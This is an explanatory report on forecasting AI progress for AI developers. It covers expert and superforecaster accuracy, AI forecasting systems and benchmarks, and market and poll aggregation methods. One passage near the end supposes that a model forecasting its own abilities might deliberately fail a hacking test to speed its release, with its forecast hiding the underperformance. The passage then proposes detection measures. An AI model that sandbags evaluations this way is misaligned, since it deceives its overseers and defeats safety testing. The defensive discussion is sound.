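In one biology study, both specialists and generalists expected AI to progress far more slowly than it did. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters predicted when large language models (LLMs) would reach various abilities. Most participants did not expect a model to outperform the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers solving problems in virology experiments, until after 2030. In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 was already matching a group of top virologists. Matching falls slightly short of outperforming, but it still came at least five years earlier than most participants expected.

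The error matters because the median specialist thought a model that matched the top team on this test would raise the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths from 0.3% to 1.5%. A developer that relied on the specialists' dates would have planned its safeguards for a risk several years away.

Forecasters made the opposite mistake about a trial that measured practical help from LLMs. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three core laboratory tasks, such as keeping human cells alive over several generations. It randomly chose which novices could use LLMs as well as the internet. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues compared the results with predictions from 77 people.

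| | Internet only | Internet and LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Median superforecaster's prediction | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist's prediction | 30% | 40% |
| Median prediction of all 77 | 12% | 27% |

Superforecasters came closest and virologists were furthest off. With only 17 virologists in the sample, the differences between groups were not statistically significant. The virologists' main error was greatly overestimating how many novices would succeed without AI, perhaps because people who have practised a skill for years forget how hard it is to learn. The virologists added 10 points for LLMs, close to the superforecasters' 8.

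*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which METR recruited 16 experienced programmers to complete 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI tools on each task. After reading a detailed description of the trial, 34 economists predicted that AI would shorten the work by 39%, and 54 machine-learning specialists, some of them from leading AI developers, predicted 38%. The work actually took 19% longer with AI.

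The specialists had only a weak incentive to be careful. Most were offered $50 minus $50 times the square of their error, with a minimum of zero. They were predicting a ratio of completion times, so an error of 0.2 reduced the payment by just $2. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that, because of the minimum, an honest answer did not always give the best expected payment.

METR has since found signs that the slowdown did not last. It began a second study in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimates that AI shortened the returning programmers' tasks by 18%, with a confidence interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer. For the new recruits, it estimates 4%, with an interval from 15% shorter to 9% longer. Both intervals include zero, but the true gains were probably larger than the estimates, because between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they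 had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI, and others declined to take part. METR thinks AI was probably speeding programmers up by early 2026, though it cannot say by how much. The specialists may have been right that AI tools would speed programmers up but expected it too early.

In these examples, models did well on tests sooner than forecasters expected but helped people in practice less than expected. A few cases can't establish a general rule, but a developer can guard against both errors by asking forecasters separately about test results and practical effects. For practical effects, it can first ask how well people would do without AI, which the virologists got most wrong.

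### What staff know and what they want

An AI developer's staff have seen results that outsiders have not. The programmers in METR's first trial had a similar advantage, because they chose the tasks and had worked on their projects for five years on average. This familiarity helped them judge which tasks would take longer, and their forecasts of task times had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. But they could not tell whether AI was helping. They expected it to shorten the work by 24%, and after the study they believed it had saved them 20%, when it had actually slowed them down. The outside specialists' forecasts were even further off.

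METR's survey in early 2026 suggests that feedback may make people more cautious. The 349 respondents typically said that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR phrased the question. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group. They may have learned from the earlier trial, they may have overreacted to it, or their work may suit AI less well. METR weakly favours the first explanation. It advises AI developers that run such surveys to prioritise managers or productivity researchers, who might give less biased answers than the people doing the work.

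Forecasters' own interests can also bias their forecasts. A manager whose product launch depends on a model staying below a capability threshold has a reason to give a low probability that the model will cross it, while a safety researcher asking for a larger budget has a reason to give a high one. There is little public evidence on how much such motives distort forecasts at AI developers, but economists who studied Google's first internal prediction market found that staff were too optimistic about outcomes that were good for the company.

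Experts in testing AI can also be too cautious in their forecasts. In February 2026, a writer who works at METR said on the blog Planned Obsolescence that her January forecasts for software engineering that year already felt "much too conservative". This is one person's account, but she was unusually well placed to judge.

Public forecasters cannot make up for a lack of inside information, but an open contest can still help find talented ones. An open survey such as AI Digest's annual one collects many answers cheaply, and the organiser can invite the most accurate participants to later rounds.

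### A rule for mixing the groups

A developer can take the median forecast of each group it trusts, give the medians equal weight, and investigate any disagreement that could change the decision.

Suppose 40 staff, eight outside security specialists and eight superforecasters estimate the chance that a model will cross a capability threshold. The group medians are 35%, 30% and 10%. A single median of all 56 people would mostly reflect the staff's views, because there are more of them. The average of the three medians is 25%, which is above the 20% tipping point in the earlier safeguards example, so the team would build the safeguards early. If it used only the superforecasters' median, it would wait. Before spending $2 million, the team should find out why the groups disagree. It should give the staff's forecast more weight if they have seen a worrying test result, and less if they are all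 relying on the same chart.

A pilot study by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute shows how to investigate a disagreement. Eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029, meaning that some two-year period would bring as much growth in "effective compute" as the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute combines extra computing power with improvements in how developers use it. The AI specialists' median estimate was 20%, and the superforecasters' was 8%.

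They then repeated the forecast, assuming that AI systems had beaten human researchers at month-long, open-ended projects. The medians became 20.5% and 18%. Most of the gap disappeared because the superforecasters changed their forecasts, so a developer could largely settle this disagreement by running such a test. A test with day-long tasks would have been much less useful, since many participants already expected AI to pass it by 2027.

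No such test resolved the two groups' disagreement about the consequences. Superforecasters gave each of four extreme events, such as a halving of the world's energy use within a year, a median probability below 0.5%. The specialists' medians were all above 18%, and a wide gap remained even when both groups assumed that progress had sped up tenfold. The developer should report both numbers, because an average would represent neither group's view. METR treats all these results as suggestive, because the groups were small and some individual answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

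The evidence for the rule is strongest for using medians and for weighting superforecasters and specialists equally. In the 2022 tournament, taking the median greatly improved accuracy, and the two groups were almost equally accurate. Giving staff equal weight is a judgement, which a developer should revise once it has scored a few dozen staff forecasts against those of outsiders.

Mixing groups also helps only a little when they all err in the same direction, as they did on the tournament's AI and climate questions and in both trials. Superforecasters gave the tournament's four AI results an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists gave them 24.6%. An equal mix would have given about 17%, which is better than the superforecasters' average but worse than the specialists'. For benchmark questions, a developer can therefore show every forecaster the current trend line and ask for a reason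 for any departure from it.

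## Using AI systems as forecasters

An AI forecaster is an AI system that researches questions and states probabilities. Most are ordinary language models run by a program that guides them through the research and gives them tools such as web search. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), the best of these systems matched or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions by November 2026. A developer can now get hundreds of forecasts that it could not afford to buy from people. It is much less clear how well these systems predict AI progress.

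### How an AI forecaster works

To forecast the earlier question of whether Model X will solve at least 60% of the tasks in an internal hacking test by June 30, the system splits it into smaller questions, such as what the previous model scored and how much more computing power Model X has used. It searches for answers and discards results that are old or irrelevant. It also looks for a base rate, which is how often similar things have happened. If the previous model scored 48%, and four of the company's last ten models gained at least 12 points on similar tests, the base rate is 40%. The system then adjusts for anything unusual about Model X.

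An AI forecasting system usually makes the forecast several times, often with different models, and combines the answers. If five runs give 38%, 45%, 47%, 52% and 90%, the average is 54% but the median is 47%. The median is safer if the 90% came from misreading the question.

Cassi AI, a forecasting company, has several models make forecasts and another model read their reasoning and produce a final probability, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Metaculus runs simpler systems. Each system gets a news summary and a prompt that asks for the time remaining, the outcome if nothing changes, one scenario that leads to "yes" and one that leads to "no".

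Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a trial in which a system from the company FutureSearch forecast whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The system took five minutes, cited 212 sources, cost $8 and gave a probability of 7%. A competing system from Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. Their agreement is reassuring, but the forecasts can't be checked against the outcome until 2040.

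The main strengths of these systems are speed and persistence. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, recalls that Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from official Ethiopian documents to answer one question. He works with Preseen, but he also reports that AI forecasters cannot open some web pages, sometimes misapply the rules of probability and are sometimes overconfident in their reasoning.

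### Contests between people and AI

In 2024, AI forecasters were still clearly behind human forecasters. *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues, 2024) tested Google's PaLM 2 on questions from the company's internal prediction market and compared it with the employees who traded there. The model forecast poorly and tended to call most events unlikely, which can look like skill when most events do not happen. If 80% of questions resolve "no", someone who answers 20% every time gets a Brier score of 0.16, much better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%, without knowing anything about the individual questions.

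Two years later, AI systems were near the top of open contests. The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal tournament, open to people and AI, with about 50 questions on current events. In spring 2026, people took the top two places and Preseen's system came third. Metaculus users then gave a 15% chance that an AI would win the summer cup. On August 20, an AI was leading and AI systems held five of the top ten places. By November, Alexander was citing the cup as a contest in which AI systems equalled or beat the best human forecasters.

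Luck can greatly affect scores on fifty questions, and in a contest with hundreds of entrants, someone lucky is likely to place well. Another Preseen system was in the spring top ten but was about 40th in the summer standings when Astral Codex Ten looked at them.

FutureEval, also run by Metaculus, is a more careful comparison. In spring 2026, 173 AI forecasters ("bots") answered 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, and Metaculus hid their answers from the bots. It then formed a team of the ten bots that had done best on the other questions, so that luck on the shared questions could not affect the selection. It combined the forecasts within each team and compared the results.

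On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 × ln(b/p), where b is the probability the bots gave to the actual outcome and p is the probability the professionals gave it. For example, the bots score about −20 if they gave the outcome 41% and the professionals gave it 50%. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports these results.

| Season | Bot team's average score | Were the professionals significantly ahead? |
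|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The gap between the bot team and the professional team nearly vanished within a year. The summer difference had a p-value of 0.935, meaning that two equally good teams would differ by at least that much about 94% of the time. The teams may still differ slightly, because the 95% confidence interval for spring ran from −4.87 to 2.37. Individual professionals did better than individual bots, with nine of the ten professionals beating every bot in spring and four doing so in summer. A developer that wants professional-level accuracy should therefore combine several good AI forecasters instead of relying on one.

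### ForecastBench and its 2024 baseline

ForecastBench is the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark for AI forecasters. All its questions are about events that have not happened yet, so the answers cannot be in a model's training data. Half of the questions come from public forecasting sites. A program generates the rest from data series. One such question is whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%.

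*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) initially found that the best models were about as accurate as the median forecast from a survey of the public, and significantly less accurate than the superforecasters' median. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) found that superforecasters were still modestly more accurate. By July 2026, the institute no longer found a statistically significant difference in accuracy between the superforecasters and Cassi's system (p = 0.41), and the same was true of systems from xAI and Google DeepMind.

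Harford (2026) reports in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that, by autumn, the best AI forecasters scored 68.8 on the benchmark's index, compared with 68.9 for superforecasters and 62.8 for ordinary people. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 50, and a perfect forecaster scores 100. Someone who gave every actual outcome a probability of 68.9% would score 68.9, which corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.097.

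In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objects that the human forecasts in this comparison date from July 2024 and that the superforecasters worked largely alone, with little updating. They normally discuss questions and revise their answers, and earlier experiments found that teams beat individuals. Good Judgment also thinks many of the questions are too easy to answer from databases, and wants a new contest on questions from people with real decisions to make.

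The institute had already conceded in its July announcement that its comparison "relies on a statistical extrapolation that grows less reliable over time", and it planned to collect new superforecasts in autumn 2026. Good Judgment replied that after another one-off round, the comparison would just start growing less reliable again. It also cited Metaculus's finding that professionals led the bots "by a large margin", but that finding covers the earlier seasons of FutureEval, not the two in 2026.

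An outside analysis, *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), can be used to check part of the objection. It explains how ForecastBench compares people and AI systems that answered different questions. For questions from forecasting sites, ForecastBench subtracts the Brier score of the site's own crowd forecast, or "market price", from the forecaster's. On the 57 such questions that have resolved, the 39 superforecasters scored 0.0830 and the market scored 0.1003, a difference of −0.0173. Cassi's difference on its own questions was −0.0220, slightly better than the superforecasters'.

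This comparison is fair only if the market is equally hard to beat on both sets of questions. Dominus found that the average forecaster gains more on the market when the market price is near 50%. But correcting for the superforecasters' mix of questions changed their result only from −0.0173 to −0.0179, so an unlucky mix probably doesn't explain the AI systems' success. The correction cannot show how well superforecasters would do today if they worked in teams and used AI to help with research.

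Good Judgment also complains that forecasters on ForecastBench can see the market price for many questions, which matters more to a developer. An older model, GPT-4.5, gave forecasts that were almost perfectly correlated with those prices (0.994). Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market price available to them. When ForecastBench ran its own basic models on these questions, their median index score was 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, and the lower score is barely better than always forecasting 50%. Copying the price would have scored 70.9.

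A developer's private test has no public market price for an AI forecaster to copy. The basic models lacked the tools of specialised systems, so 51.5 understates how well a good AI forecaster would do on such a test. In July, 17 systems ranked above the superforecasters on an early leaderboard of data-series questions, which also have no market price. But looking up long records helps with those questions, and a new model's abilities may have no long record.

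### Can AI forecasters predict AI results?

Predicting which of two experiments will work better is one of the more useful things an AI forecaster could do for a developer. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of competing research ideas from published papers and asked a version of GPT-4.1 which idea had scored higher on a set of benchmarks. They had trained this version on about 6,000 other pairs and given it a tool for finding papers. All of the test papers came out after the original model's training data ended.

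The system picked the better idea 77% of the time, against 50% for guessing. On ideas about language processing, it was right 64.4% of the time, compared with 48.9% for human experts. It was right 63.6% of the time on unpublished ideas, which it could not have read about. OpenAI's o3, with no special training, did no better than chance, so a strong general model is not necessarily good at this. These models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

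Choosing between two ideas is also easier than predicting when a model will cross a capability threshold. According to Alexander, the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated the pace of AI progress every year. His example is from summer 2026, when they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. A single miss on a 5% forecast proves little, and Alexander reports that some experts do not think there is a problem, but the misses have mostly been in the same direction.

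The instructions may be part of the cause. Metaculus tells its bots in the prompt that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo, because "the world changes slowly most of the time". A similar habit hurt superforecasters' AI forecasts in the 2022 tournament, so a developer could leave that line out of the prompt for questions about benchmarks.

A developer could also test an AI forecaster on the developer's own past experiments. For example, it could take 200 finished training experiments, give the forecaster each plan without the result, and ask for a prediction. It could then compare the forecaster's accuracy with that of researchers who also have not seen the results. Outsiders cannot run this test, and it would be more informative than a public leaderboard. The test is valid only if the results are not in the model's training data and its search tools cannot find them.

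Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions in about 2025 and found that the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought that AI was still behind top superforecasters. The institute is working on a better measure. The original ForecastBench question sets included 500 questions about combinations of two events, but Karger and colleagues did not ask people any of them because expert forecasters are expensive.

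AI might eventually help with the problem described earlier, in which a condition changes the forecast without causing the outcome. An AI forecaster could estimate the result separately for every combination of background facts, then compare cases that differ only in the decision. Ten yes-or-no facts make 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, far too many for people to forecast one by one. The institute is testing this approach in *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens. A developer can do something similar by repeating a small training run with one setting changed.

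### Adding AI forecasters to an internal market

At $8 each, AI forecasts on 200 questions cost $1,600, and repeating them weekly for three months costs about $21,000. A team of superforecasters can cost thousands of dollars and take weeks to answer one question. A developer using AI forecasters can therefore ask about every test it plans to run on a new model, including obscure ones that no employee would spend an hour on.

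An AI forecaster can also keep prices up to date in a market with few traders, where a price may not move for days after important news. The system would repeat its research each morning and trade towards its own forecast. Employees would then need to trade only when they had information the system lacked, such as that a training run had failed overnight. The organiser should limit how much play money the system can stake, or its trades could outweigh those of the employees.

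Staff may learn less if they stop forecasting altogether. Harford argues that thinking through a question is often as valuable as the resulting forecast, because it brings experts and decision-makers together. A developer could leave routine questions to AI and keep a few important ones for staff to discuss.

Adding more bots adds little information if they make the same mistakes, and many run on the same few models and read the same news. If each bot has a typical error of 10 points and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging 100 of them reduces the typical error only to 9 points, by the formula from the first section. One of the stronger bots in FutureEval's spring season included xAI's model Grok partly because Grok's errors differed from those of other models. Weak bots can also make the combined forecast worse. In the summer season, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, while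 a team of the best ten scored −0.26.

Employees can pick up an AI system's errors by copying its forecasts. If 40 people see an AI forecast of 30% before they answer, their median may mostly repeat it. The organiser can collect staff forecasts before showing the AI forecast and keep the two sets separate, to see where they disagree and later find out which was right.

**A model that forecasts its own abilities** may guess too low, because its training data mostly describes older and weaker models. It may also be able to influence the outcome. Suppose a model predicts a 10% chance that it will pass a hacking test, and passing would delay its release. If its training has given it a tendency to seek release, it could deliberately fail the test. Its forecast would then get a good Brier score, which would hide the deliberate failure.

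A developer can reduce this risk by using a different model to forecast, preferably one from another company if the developer can share the information safely. It should also keep the forecasts away from the model under test and compare them with staff forecasts and a simple trend line. If the tested model scores far below all of these predictions, the developer should investigate before treating the result as good news.

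## Collecting and combining the forecasts

The organiser has to turn the forecasters' views into a single number, whether the forecasters are people, AI systems or both. A market does this through trading, while a prediction poll uses a formula. Markets are better known, but well-run polls did at least as well in the large experiments that compared the two.

### Order books

Most exchanges use an order book, which is a list of offers to buy and sell. Suppose an internal market asks whether Model X will pass its hacking test. One engineer offers to buy "yes" contracts at 40 cents, and another offers to sell them at 55. No trade happens until someone accepts one of these prices or makes a better offer. A third engineer who puts the chance at 50% won't buy at 55 or sell at 40. She can post her own offer, but it may wait for days. The organiser sees only the price of the last trade, which could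 be a month old.

Traders also have a good reason not to trade. Every gain in an order-book market is another trader's loss, so an engineer should wonder why anyone wants to take the other side of her bet. If the seller works on the training team, he probably knows something she doesn't. *Designing Markets for Prediction* (Chen and Pennock, 2010) cites a theorem that perfectly rational traders would never trade in such a market, because each would suspect the other of knowing more. Stock markets have plenty of people who trade for reasons other than having better information, but a company market with 30 traders may not.

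### A market that always quotes a price

A market scoring rule solves this problem by having software take the other side of every trade, at a price set by a formula. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, presented the idea as a way to make markets work with few traders. The most common version is the logarithmic market scoring rule. The software tracks how many contracts traders hold on each of n outcomes (q₁, q₂ and so on) and calculates

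C = b × ln(e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b) + … + e^(qₙ/b)).

C is the cost function, and b is a number that the organiser chooses. A trader pays the difference between C after her trade and C before it. The current price of outcome i is

e^(qᵢ/b) ÷ (e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b) + … + e^(qₙ/b)).

Suppose b is 100, the outcomes are "yes" and "no", and nobody has traded yet. C is 100 × ln 2 = 69.3, and both prices are 0.50. An engineer buys 50 "yes" contracts, which raises C to 100 × ln(e^0.5 + 1) = 97.4. She pays the difference, 28.1 tokens, and the price of "yes" rises to 0.62. If the model passes, she collects 50 tokens, for a profit of 21.9. If it fails, she loses the 28.1 she paid.

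Her profit of 21.9 is also 100 × ln(0.62/0.50), and her loss is 100 × ln(0.38/0.50), apart from rounding. Her payoff is therefore the improvement in a logarithmic score, which rewards honesty as the Brier score does. A trader who trades only once maximizes her expected profit by moving the price to the probability she believes. A trader who plans to trade again may do better by misleading the others first.

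Each trader in effect takes over the forecast from the previous trader, so the organiser pays only for the difference between the first price and the last, however many people trade. If all outcomes start at the same price, the most the organiser can lose is b × ln n, or 69.3 in this example. The loss approaches this limit when traders push the price of the correct outcome almost to 1.

The organiser's maximum loss is higher if the market opens at unequal prices. At an opening price of 0.15, the organiser could lose 100 × ln(1/0.15) = 190 tokens if the model passes. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) nevertheless recommends opening at the organiser's own estimate, because this minimises the expected loss. If 0.15 is a fair estimate, the expected loss is at most 42 tokens.

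A larger b makes the price harder to move and raises the organiser's possible loss. The table shows the effect of buying 50 "yes" contracts when the opening price is 0.50.

| b | Cost of 50 contracts | New price | Most the organiser can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43.1 | 0.99 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 28.1 | 0.62 | 69.3 |
| 250 | 26.2 | 0.55 | 173.3 |
| 1,000 | 25.3 | 0.51 | 693.1 |

If b is 10, one careless trade can make an uncertain event look certain, but if b is 1,000, a small group may run out of tokens before the price reaches the probability they believe is right. Chen and Pennock call the choice "more art than science". One way to choose b is to decide how far a single person should be able to move the price. A trader who spends s tokens on "yes" moves the price from 0.50 to 1 − 0.5 × e^(−s/b). If people typically stake 100 tokens on a question, setting b to 300 lets one person move the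 price to 0.64 and five people who agree move it to 0.91.

The logarithmic rule also suits conditional questions. Hanson proves that a bet on one event given another doesn't change the price of the second event. Engineers can bet on whether Model X will pass if the company pays for a larger training run, without distorting the forecast of whether it will pay. The price still doesn't show what effect the larger run would have. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 combinations of answers, and one market covering them all has the same maximum loss as ten separate markets with the same b. However, computing updates to so many linked prices can become very slow.

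Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Crowd prediction systems*, tested whether market scoring rules produce more accurate forecasts than order books in practice. The Good Judgment Project had randomly assigned more than 1,300 people to one kind of market or the other in a tournament funded by IARPA. Over 147 questions, mostly about world politics and economics, the market scoring rule was more accurate, with an average Brier score of 0.211 against 0.245 for the order book (p = 0.024). These scores use the doubled scale, on which always answering 50% on yes-or-no questions scores 0.5.

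The order book did worst on questions with fewer than 100 traders, though its disadvantage was only weakly related to the number of traders. It also lagged early in a question's life, when a developer planning safeguards months ahead most needs forecasts, but almost caught up by the end.

### Combining answers from a poll

Suppose three specialists put the chance that Model X will pass at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. An organiser could combine their answers in several ways.

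| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Median | The middle answer | 0.70 |
| Mean | (0.6 + 0.7 + 0.9) ÷ 3 | 0.73 |
| Geometric mean of odds | ∛(1.5 × 2.33 × 9) = 3.16, or odds of 3.16 to 1 | 0.76 |
| Mean with four times the weight on the third specialist | (0.6 + 0.7 + 4 × 0.9) ÷ 6 | 0.82 |

As with repeated AI forecasts, the median is the safest choice when one answer may be a mistake. The geometric mean of odds is the most sensitive to extreme answers, and would rise to 0.88 if the third specialist had answered 0.99. An answer of exactly 1 would make the geometric mean 1 whatever the others answered, so an organiser who uses this method should limit answers to a range such as 0.01 to 0.99.

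The best formula also depends on why people disagree. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) works out which rule is correct in different situations and uses simulations to measure how much worse the results are with the wrong one. The mean is right when each forecast assumes a different case, only one case applies and each is equally likely. This could happen if two engineers read an ambiguous question differently. Multiplying the odds is right when the forecasters start from even odds and have independent evidence, like the two engineers in the first section whose separate forecasts of 70% implied a combined forecast of 84%.

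In the simulations, a gambler who averaged independent evidence, or who multiplied odds when only one of two readings applied, typically had a little over half as much money after ten even-odds bets as one who used the right rule.

In real groups, people's evidence usually overlaps partly, so the best forecast often lies between the average of their forecasts and the result of multiplying their odds. According to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), one of the best methods is to take the geometric mean of the odds and then extremise it.

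**Extremising** corrects an average that is too timid by pushing it away from 0.5. If the average is p, the new forecast is

pᵃ ÷ (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ),

where an exponent a above 1 makes the forecast more extreme. For the two engineers with separate evidence, an exponent of 2 turns their average of 70% into the correct 84%. Atanasov and colleagues used 1.5 for ordinary forecasters, which would turn the three specialists' mean of 0.73 into 0.82. For superforecasters they used 1.32, which would give 0.79. They chose these values by finding what would have worked best in earlier seasons.

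Extremising helps when forecasters have different evidence, but does harm when they all have the same evidence. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) finds that extremising does not always improve a forecast, but that a small amount is more likely to help than to hurt when forecasters' information differs. Forecasts from staff who see the same charts and have the same managers may need none. An organiser can start with a = 1 (no extremising) and raise it only if the group's past forecasts were too cautious.

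Pushing the average forecast away from 50% can also be the wrong correction. Suppose an event normally happens 20% of the time, and two engineers with separate evidence both move from 20% to 50%. Their average is 50%, which extremising leaves unchanged. But each engineer's evidence has multiplied the odds by four, so together they should raise the odds from 1:4 to 4:1, or 80%. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) proposes methods that take the starting probability into account. For a developer, using them means asking what forecasters would have said before they saw the new evidence.

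Weighting by past accuracy helps once people have a track record. In Scientific American's *The Best Bet in Crowd Prediction*, the psychologist Pavel Atanasov writes that about twenty questions were enough to start giving better forecasters more influence. People who updated often and in small steps also tended to be more accurate, but self-rated experts were not reliably better. The Good Judgment Project eventually gave its most accurate ordinary forecaster about 16 times the weight of the median one. A developer that used such weights after only five resolved questions would mostly be rewarding luck.

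Forecasts can also go out of date. Someone who answered in January and never returned may not know about a test in March. The Good Judgment Project used roughly the most recent fifth of ordinary teams' forecasts on each question, and kept superforecasters' answers in the average for longer.

### Markets against polls

*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov et al., 2017) reported the first large experiment to compare prediction markets with polls. The Good Judgment Project randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to trade in an order-book market or to answer polls, alone or in teams. They forecast 261 events over two seasons.

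The market beat the simple average of the poll answers. But team polls beat the market when the researchers favoured recent forecasts, gave accurate forecasters more weight and adjusted the result for past calibration errors. The team polls' advantage was largest at the start of long-running questions. Atanasov put the reduction in error at 10% to 20%, and noted that nobody had tested whether real money and thousands of traders would have helped the market.

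The order book may have made the market less accurate. The 2024 study therefore compared team polls with markets that used a market scoring rule instead. The table shows Brier scores for both on 136 questions, again on the doubled scale.

| Forecasters | Market scoring rule | Team poll |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (404 in the market, 430 in the poll) | 0.215 | 0.203 |
| Superforecasters (122 in the market, 139 in the poll) | 0.173 | 0.156 |

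Polls scored slightly better in both rows, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). Using superforecasters cut the error by about 21%, though there were fewer than a third as many of them. A simple average of the superforecasters' poll answers scored 0.166, better than the most elaborate formula did with ordinary forecasters. Many superforecasters had chosen their method or stayed with the one they knew, so the second row does not compare randomly assigned groups.

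Part of the market's small disadvantage was easy to fix. Extremising the superforecasters' market prices with an exponent of 1.32 improved the prices' score from 0.173 to 0.161. A market organiser can therefore adjust the market price as they would a poll average.

A developer can also use both methods at once. *Are markets more accurate than polls* (Dana, Atanasov and colleagues, 2019) found that combining market prices with the traders' own stated probabilities was significantly more accurate than using the prices alone. The software for an internal market could ask for a probability with each trade, which takes a few seconds and gives the organiser more information than the trade does.

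Recent comparisons come from companies with a commercial interest in the results. In Good Judgment's *Testing Polymarket’s “Most Accurate” Claim*, superforecasters averaged a Brier score of 0.135 on central banks' interest-rate decisions, against 0.159 for Polymarket. The test covered 1,756 daily forecasts, but many were about the same meetings, so they provide much less evidence than 1,756 separate questions would. Hypermind (2026) reports that its play-money market was about as accurate and well calibrated as Polymarket and Kalshi. None of these tests used questions about a company's unreleased products, where a few insiders may know most of the answer.

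### The Delphi method

A small group can learn more from exchanging reasons than from trading. In the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, each person privately sends a forecast and an explanation to a facilitator. The facilitator circulates them without names, and everyone forecasts again. The process usually takes two or three rounds.

In the example of the three specialists, the first round might reveal that the one who answered 0.9 had seen Model X break into a practice network. The others could then raise their forecasts, or point out that the practice network had a known flaw. Anonymous answers make it easier to disagree with the head of research, though in a group of 15, people may guess who wrote what.

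The main risk is that people move towards the group's answer only because it is the group's answer. The final forecasts then agree closely without containing any new information. The organiser should keep the first-round forecasts and score both rounds to find out whether the discussion helps.

### Rewarding honest forecasts

The Good Judgment Project rewarded effort and accuracy differently. In the later seasons, everyone who made at least 25 forecasts received a $250 gift certificate, however accurate they were. The most accurate forecasters appeared on a leaderboard, and superforecasters could attend workshops with their travel paid. Traders in the project's markets used play money.

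Play money works better as an incentive if people can run out of it. Everyone on Hypermind starts with the same amount and gets no refills, so poor forecasters lose influence over prices. The best traders share cash prizes.

A single prize for first place encourages people to exaggerate. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two forecasters who put the probability of an event at 0.8 and 0.9. If both answer honestly, the forecaster who believes 0.8 wins only if the event does not happen, so she thinks she has a 20% chance of the prize. If she answers 0.95 instead, she gives a forecast she believes is less accurate, but she wins whenever the event happens, which raises her chance to 80%.

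Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games on the data science site Kaggle, modelled what his competitors would submit as well as who would win each game, then looked for the entry with the best chance of a prize. An AI developer would rather have its engineers spend their time studying the AI model than predicting each other's entries.

Luck can also put a weaker forecaster in first place. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) uses simulations to show that the winner of a large tournament is less likely than people expect to be one of the best forecasters.

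Witkowski and colleagues prove that no rule without an element of chance can always make honesty strictly the best strategy in a contest for one prize. Their solution is a lottery in which better forecasts earn a better chance of winning. With n forecasters, each person's chance is

1/n + (1/n) × (her score − the average score of the others),

where the score is one minus the squared gap between forecast and outcome. In the example, the forecaster who believes 0.8 has a 50.5% chance of winning by her own estimate if she is honest and the other answers 0.9. If she exaggerates to 0.95, her chance falls to 49.4%. Honesty is now the better strategy, but only slightly.

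The lottery also does little to reward skill in a large group. Among 200 people, nobody's chance of winning can exceed 1%. Witkowski and colleagues therefore suggest holding a separate lottery for each question and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With enough independent questions, this almost always picks the most accurate person. But AI questions are often not independent, because one strong model can settle a dozen benchmark questions at once.

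A simple alternative for an internal market is to turn final play-money balances into raffle tickets, as Google did. Doubling a balance then doubles the chance of winning each draw, so a trader gains nothing on average from a wild bet at fair odds. The organiser can offer several modest prizes and publish a leaderboard that covers many questions.

Paying everyone according to their Brier score also encourages honesty, but the incentive is weak unless the budget is large. With 200 staff, 20 questions and a maximum of $5 per answer, the company could owe $20,000. Yet someone who improved her score from 0.25 to 0.15 would earn only 50 cents more per question.

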